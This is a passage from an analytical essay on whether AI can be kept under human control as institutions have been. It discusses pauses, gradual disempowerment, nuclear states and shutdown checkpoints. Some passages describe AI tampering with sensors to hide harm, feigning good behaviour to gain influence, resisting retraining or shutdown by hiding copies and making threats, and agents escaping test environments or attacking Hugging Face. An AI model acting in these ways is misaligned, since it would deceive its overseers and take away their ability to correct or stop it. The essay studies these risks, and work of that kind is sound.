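If people can't correct AI fast enough, they can try to slow its development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation, and committed Anthropic to the evaluators regardless of what others did. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) summarises his warning that, unless development slows, an AI system may be able to direct large numbers of agents and seize control of the whole internet in six months to a year.

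That would be between March and September 2027. The forecast comes from the head of a company that sells such systems, and nobody can check it yet. If it is right, legislators have little time. Australia's legislation might arrive within that period, but a process as long as the one that produced the AI Act would be barely a fifth of the way through.

A pause is most useful to organizations that can already correct problems quickly. During its 11-day pause in September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments and fixed the flaws they found before resuming. Eleven days make no difference to an agency that needs four years to write a rule. The agency would benefit only if developers slowed down for years or the government used the pause to put an emergency rule in place.

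Competition makes long pauses hard to sustain. A company that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up, and its investors will notice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September, said both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Competition is a reason to doubt voluntary pauses, but it also helps explain why OpenAI asks for mandatory rules, which would bind its competitors too.

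Governments compete as well, and President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, saying the technology is vital to American interests. A slowdown confined to American companies could help foreign ones. That argument is much weaker against alarms, reporting deadlines and evaluators, which take up little of developers' time. It also conflicts with public opinion, at least in the poll that CBS News cites, where 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

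### Preparing before the speed arrives

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that institutions should do much of their work before AI speeds up. They think AI could soon produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the normal speed, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. New weapons, new ways to seize power and new kinds of minds might appear within a few years of one another, while parliaments and courts kept working at about their current pace.

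MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems should wait, because people will soon have much better AI to advise them. But other decisions will come before that advice is available, and some opportunities will close early. For example, a group that uses AI to take control of a state is unlikely to let anyone reconsider afterwards. Some safeguards are also easier to agree on while nobody knows who would benefit from not having them.

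The AI Act shows the main difficulty with this advice. European legislators prepared early but for the wrong thing, because in 2021 few people expected one model to be able to write code, give legal advice and attack a website. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals are safest where they depend least on predicting what AI will be able to do. For example, Services Australia could have given AI developers a phone number that someone answers at night, which would have saved time whatever kind of agent had broken in.

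## Whether speed and self-redesign explain why institutions have stayed controllable

According to premise 3, institutions have stayed controllable because they react at human speed and cannot rewrite their members' minds. One way to test this claim is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the effect changes. If an AI that could neither act faster than humans nor redesign itself would still be harder to control than a corporation, some other difference must matter too. If an institution that can act very fast has stayed under control, something other than slowness must have restrained it.

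### AI at human speed

A hypothetical AI system does any office job about as well as a competent professional, and no faster. It can't alter its own thinking, though human engineers release a slightly better version every year or two. One copy would be about as dangerous as one employee. But a copy costs much less than a salary and anyone can start another, so after some years companies and governments are running billions of them.

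*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies in roughly this way, without a sudden jump in AI ability or any AI system that seeks power. Economies and states serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and companies need workers.

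An employer who replaces one worker with AI saves money and very slightly weakens this second kind of influence. Once most employers do this, the government gets its revenue mainly from the owners of AI and has less reason to listen to anyone else. The owners can also spend their money on changing the law, so people who have lost influence in the economy lose it in politics too. No one decides to hand over control in this process, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes as a build-up of local delegations, many of them rational for whoever makes them.

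The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expects AI to be much better at achieving goals that people can measure quickly than the goals they care about. Police can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, for example, so an automated police force might learn to suppress complaints. At first people would notice and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for people to repair without more AI, which would itself be pursuing something measurable. Christiano thinks people really would be getting richer for a while, and whatever was taking control from them would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. They might therefore never agree that anything had gone wrong.

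Christiano also describes a more sudden failure. Some AI systems might seek influence and behave well only because good behaviour earns it. Society could come to depend on them so heavily that it would not recover if many failed together, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. Or military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. He says faster progress would make all of this worse, but he would be worried even if people had several years to respond.

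In their reply to Grace, Jenner and Treutlein agree that people probably won't build AI that they know will turn out badly, but they doubt that people will always know. If developers train a system to produce results that look good to them, it may learn to tamper with the sensors they rely on. Safety methods could also work well on weaker systems and then fail quite abruptly on a more capable one. If a system tampers with the sensors, nobody detects the harm, so the correction cycle never starts, however slowly the system acts.

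In the simple model of delayed correction, a correction has to be both prompt and stronger than the growth of the harm, so slowness alone isn't enough to keep harm under control. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people's power to correct anything shrinks year by year, and once it falls below the growth rate of the harm, they fail even if they respond instantly. The reply from speed and self-redesign covers how fast harm grows and how late correction comes, but not how much power the correctors have.

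### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out how people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička therefore expects serious conflict over AI well before any smooth slide into powerlessness is complete, and warns that the conflict may itself do great damage.

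This in effect defends premise 3, since people need time to organise. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform, but he thinks most would be badly directed, and that countries which slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. So the disagreement is about whether resistance would work.

History gives some support to Christiano. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, say they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed. The closest to a success that the three philosophers mention is in New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol. People have restrained other technologies, such as CFCs, when the danger was clear, but replacing a worker with AI brings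 an immediate saving and no visible harm to the public.

Resistance would also get harder with time. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. By then, he said, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want people to reverse the change. Even if the AI workers had no preferences, a country that switched them off would lose most of its economy.

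AI at human speed would probably be safer than fast AI, because people would have years to notice and object. It would still be more dangerous than a corporation, which can't grow without hiring people or buying from them.

### Slow AI that retrains itself

Suppose the same system could also retrain itself once a year. Regulators would have time to examine each version, but their findings might not apply to the next one. A company's directors are still human however often it reorganises, so a court can expect next year's directors to fear prison as much as this year's do. A retrained model might no longer accept being switched off, and nobody could tell by looking at its weights.

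Human engineers who retrain a model face the same problem, but they choose what to train it for and can stop if a test goes badly. A system that retrained itself would make those choices, and if it had picked up a bad goal, it could train its successor to keep it. Self-redesign can therefore make AI harder to correct even when it happens slowly, so it could contribute to Grace's gradual route to catastrophe in a way that speed alone could not.

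### States that can act within minutes

Human institutions can also do enormous harm quickly. Some of Grace's readers thought governments a better comparison than corporations for this reason. Nine states together own about 12,000 nuclear warheads. These states may argue for years about buying a new missile, but they can launch a ballistic missile within minutes of an order and can't recall it afterward. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, or less if it comes from a submarine, so a president who received a warning might have ten minutes to decide whether to respond.

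On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to respond, which was too little time for courts or regulators to do anything useful. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. The safeguard was a person inside the system who doubted its warning, rather than the slowness of Soviet institutions.

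Nuclear-armed states have so far avoided nuclear war even though, at least once a crisis has begun, they lack the protection that premise 3 describes. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent in each of the 77 years since, the world would have had a 46 percent chance of avoiding one, so this record is limited reassurance. A nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, but Cappelen and colleagues think that over thousands of years states pose a serious risk of catastrophes on the scale of extinction.

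These facts weaken both sides of the argument. People who take comfort from institutions have to include the ones with nuclear weapons. And if institutions have behaved well because they are slow, it is unclear why their fastest and most destructive decisions have turned out no worse.

### Members who refuse

Petrov is an example of how any institution made up of people is restrained by what those people are willing to do. Yudkowsky notes on Arbital that even a tobacco company consists of people who might balk at being turned into paperclips. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow planned to storm the Russian parliament, but special forces officers declined to lead the assault, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

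Fear of punishment also helps. A company might profit from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the employees who arranged it would risk prison and get little of the money. People are much less likely to refuse when the harm is slow and falls on strangers. Cigarette companies, for example, never ran short of staff. People are most likely to refuse an order that would kill them and their families, which may be why no company has tried to wipe out humanity.

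AI models can refuse as well, because developers train them to turn down some requests. But copies of one model may all make the same choice, and nobody can send a copy to prison. (The July attack on Hugging Face is mild evidence that copies can differ, since hundreds of the agents on the message board did not join in.)

An employer can eliminate human refusal by replacing the people, whatever the speed of action. Even if the people stay, high action speed can make their refusal useless, because an employee can't refuse to take part in something that ended before she heard of it. Self-redesign could remove the refusals that developers trained into a model.

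### Rivals of equal strength

Competitors constrain companies, and other states constrain governments, none of which has ever ruled the whole world. Germany's courts and civil service did not stop the Nazi government, and most German soldiers obeyed orders, but rival states defeated the regime in 1945.

Cappelen and colleagues point out that deterrence between states requires roughly comparable power. Humanity might be unable to threaten a superintelligent AI with anything it had reason to fear. Other AI systems might be able to, which could help people. As a simple model, suppose each superintelligent system has an even chance of sharing human values. With a single system, humanity survives half the time. With many, about half of them share human values, and if all of them bargain instead of fighting, people should end up with about half the world's resources, which most people would prefer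 to an even chance of getting everything or dying out.

The model fails if the systems fight, if a few hostile ones can destroy humanity despite the rest, or if the friendly ones are weaker because safety measures reduce their ability. It also fails if the systems are all alike. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* attributes humanity's past resilience to its many parts, which did not all fail for the same reasons. AI systems trained by several companies with similar methods and similar data might all fail for the same reasons.

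Speed matters more to this restraint than to any other discussed here. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI project that is two months ahead of its nearest competitor. Two months is a small lead between human teams, but if the leading AI begins to think a hundred times as fast as people, it can do nearly 17 years' worth of thinking before the competitor catches up. Self-redesign could widen the gap further. If all the leading systems speed up together, they can still restrain one another, but ordinary people will be like unarmed civilians among soldiers. Modern weapons have not let any single soldier conquer a country, because other soldiers have the same weapons, but civilians depend on what the soldiers decide to do.

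### Dependence on human labour

For Kulveit and colleagues, the most important restraint on institutions is their need for human cooperation. Even harsh governments need soldiers, tax collectors and engineers, any of whom can stop cooperating. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies the same reasoning to culture. Cultures have had to keep their members productive, and therefore alive, but that limit would disappear if AI did all the work.

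Countries that live on oil revenue provide a partial test, because their governments need less from their citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, compares them with states that would live on AI revenue. It exaggerates when it claims that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend a good deal on their citizens, though neither lets them vote it out of office. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is a stable democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. So other things besides dependence on citizens can keep a government responsive, and strong institutions can survive after that dependence weakens, at least for some decades.

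AI systems in 2026 still depend on people to make chips, run power stations and repair data centres. They could lose that dependence without being faster than people or redesigning themselves, as long as they and the machines they controlled could do the work well and cheaply enough. Speed would add to the pressure to remove people, because a human who has to approve every step holds up a fast process.

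### Poor coordination and limited ability

Companies are also less capable than their size suggests. Yudkowsky thinks a company's strategy is usually worse than what its smartest employee could devise, and often worse than what its chief executive could. People in a company want different things and lose a lot of time and information trying to work together. The difficulty of working together also protects governments from coups, since plotters who plan to break their promises to the state have little reason to trust one another.

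Like members of a human institution, copies of an AI model would find it hard to conspire while people were watching, but they could share information more fully and might have the same goals. These advantages come from copying and fast communication between copies, so a slow system that couldn't redesign itself could have them too.

Jenner and Treutlein worry less about corporations than about AI mainly because they think corporations are limited in ability and see no clear way for one to become more powerful than humanity. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million workers, or one in every 3,900 people worldwide. It could not overpower the rest of humanity even if its staff were perfectly loyal and its managers made decisions in a millisecond. Jenner and Treutlein accept that economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but they expect AI to gain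 ability far faster than that.

Superintelligent AI would lack this limit by definition. Self-redesign is one way AI could become superintelligent, but human researchers might also build such a system themselves, given enough time. So self-redesign is a possible cause of the dangerous difference, which is ability. Speed can't replace ability. A poor chess player given a week for every move will usually still lose to a grandmaster.

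These restraints have all operated together for as long as large institutions have existed, so slowness has never been the only one, and we can't tell from history how much each contributes.

### Checkpoints for intervention

Some people accept that superintelligent AI could be dangerous but think humanity will have many chances to stop it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of this argument from the popular press. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the idea of an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligent AI would need people to supply its energy and chips, and would protect them as people protect the plants that produce their oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then a senior executive at Google's parent company, asked whether people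 wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he did think AI posed an existential risk, mainly through misuse.)

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows.

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
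3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

The argument's conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions at these checkpoints. Swoboda and colleagues reject it because they doubt that any of the checkpoints is dependable. The table sorts their objections by the assumption each one rests on.

| Checkpoint | Objection | What the objection relies on |
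|---|---|---|
| Building it | Developers may not recognise dangerous abilities, and competitors may not agree to stop | Human ignorance and competition |
| Controlling its resources | It could make money on financial markets and persuade people to help | Superior ability, with some help from fast trading |
| Automating the economy | It could manipulate the existing economy instead | Superior ability |
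| Giving it weapons | It could break into military computers through unknown flaws | Superior ability |
| Shutting it down | It could foresee the attempt, hide copies of itself, make threats, or be too deeply embedded to remove safely | Superior ability, copying and human dependence |

Almost none of this relies on speed. A superintelligent AI no faster than a person might still foresee a shutdown and persuade someone to prevent it. Self-redesign is relevant only as one way such a system might come to exist.

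The objections to the later checkpoints are a little too quick, though, because a system could need people without obeying them. Richards and colleagues could be right that it would need people for years, since even a system that is very good at planning may have to wait for someone to mine copper and build power stations. But a company needs its workers too, and it gets their help by paying them and sometimes by misleading them.

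Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build such a system is more promising, provided that people can tell when they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to. They doubt that people can do either, because new models have shown abilities their makers did not predict, and because no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for in 2023. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that a company may stop once it has seen a specific danger, though only for days or weeks.

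Speed raises another objection to their case, one they touch on only when they mention sudden breakthroughs. A checkpoint helps only if people recognise it and can decide what to do before they pass it. If self-improvement accelerated sharply, a model might go from manageable to dangerous between two meetings of the people responsible for it. A gradual loss of control defeats the argument in a different way. Premise 1 requires distinct checkpoints, but a society that delegates one small task after another never reaches a point where everyone can see that a decision is due.

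### Speed, membership and reversibility

Whether people can recover from a harm may matter more than how fast it arrives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The table below applies a similar test to the cases compared here, the last three of which are hypothetical. People can undo most of the harm done by trading programs, even though these are among the fastest systems in the table. An AI workforce at human speed is among the slowest, but people might never be able to do without it once they had forgotten how to do its work.

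| Case | Speed | Can it redesign its own thinking? | Role of people inside it | Could people undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette company | Years for major changes | No | They make all the decisions | They can stop sales, but the deaths are permanent |
| Nuclear-armed state | Years to build weapons, minutes to launch them | No | They give the orders and can refuse them | No |
| Trading programs | Fractions of a second | No, programmers change the code | They write the rules and can stop trading | Mostly |
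| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | Hours from the first break-in to hundreds of attackers | They could not change their own weights | None, though OpenAI could shut them down | Mostly |
| AI developer that uses its own models for research | Months for each new model | In part | They set goals and approve releases | Yes, while they can withdraw a model |
| AI workforce at human speed | As fast as people | No | Fewer each year | Only until society depends on it |
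| AI at human speed that retrains itself | As fast as people, with a new version each year | Yes | They can inspect each version, if it lets them | Only while it still accepts correction |
| Fast superintelligent AI | Far faster than people | Yes | None | Probably not |
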